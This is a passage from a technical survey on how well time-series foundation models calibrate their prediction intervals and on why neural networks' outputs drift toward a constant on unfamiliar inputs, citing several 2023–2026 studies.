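| Chronos-Bolt | 0.073 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.076 |
| Sundial | 0.136 |

An error of 0.064 at both ends of an 80% interval would give about 67% coverage if the interval were too narrow and 93% if it were too wide. If both ends were too high, or both too low, by the same amount, the coverage would still be 80%.

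The closest evidence on periodic series comes from electricity prices and solar power, which have strong daily cycles. On these and air-quality data, *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) found that TabPFN-TS's intervals contained too few true values more often than those of the new model ApolloPFN, especially at the lower and middle levels. Real series also contain trends, noise and sudden changes, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to a failure to continue a periodic pattern.

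Average coverage can hide differences between forecast steps, just as it can hide a failure in a gap. If 98% of values fall below the predicted 90% quantile at the first forecast step and 82% at the last, the average can still be 90%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately at each step and for different predicted values, and finds errors that pooled figures understate. Such a test could detect intervals that are too narrow at a wave's peaks and too wide elsewhere.

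The same study used the earliest 20% of forecasts to correct the quantiles of the later ones. This improved calibration at individual steps for 62% of model-dataset combinations, with the largest gains where calibration had been worst. The correction only partly removed errors that depended on the predicted value.

The foundation models in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) output quantiles only from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10%. They can give an 80% interval directly, but a 95% interval requires an additional method.

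### Drift towards a constant

Image and text models often behave differently from one-dimensional networks on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that these models' outputs tend to approach a constant, across eight datasets, three loss functions and two kinds of architecture. The constant is often close to the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, that prediction is the average of the training labels.

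They followed the signals through the layers to find the cause. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to the directions in which the training data vary. Unfamiliar inputs have a smaller component in those directions, so their signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants added in each layer, which together come close to the best constant prediction.

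A network with two inputs can continue linearly in one direction and stay constant in another. Suppose its output is 3 + 2x₁, so it ignores x₂. Moving far along x₁ gives a straight line, while an input with a large x₂ but x₁ = 0 gives the constant 3. The usual experiments on sin(x) have only one input, so they cannot show this difference between directions. The theorem about ReLU networks and the results of Kang and colleagues can both hold for the same network, because the theorem describes an input moving indefinitely far along a line, while Kang and colleagues studied rotated digits, noisy photographs and unfamiliar styles of image, whose pixel values stay within a limited range.

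None of these experiments used a periodic target, so they bear on extrapolation in general and not specifically on oscillation.

What the drift means for confidence depends on the loss:

- **Class probabilities.** The output approaches the class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 10%. Hein's theorem gives the opposite result, confidence near 100%, but for inputs that grow without limit.
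- **A mean and a variance.** The predicted variance rises towards the variance of all the training labels. For a sine wave, a band of two standard deviations would then contain the whole wave.
- **Squared error alone.** The network predicts a value near the average and gives no indication of uncertainty.

The drift could also make ensembles misleading. If every member approaches the same constant, their disagreement shrinks as the inputs become less familiar, whereas members that extrapolate along straight lines with different slopes disagree more. Kang and colleagues did not test this. In the earlier experiments on classifiers, ensemble members still disagreed more on altered images than on familiar ones, so any drift was too small to remove the disagreement.

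A designer can use the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant prediction leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that predicts the average rewards declines to answer. On unfamiliar images, this network declined more often and received more reward than an ordinary classifier.

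But the drift is not dependable enough to be a safeguard by itself. It failed on images that an adversary had altered to cause errors, and in an age-prediction task when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces. The predicted ages rose with the noise and moved away from the average, possibly because the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.
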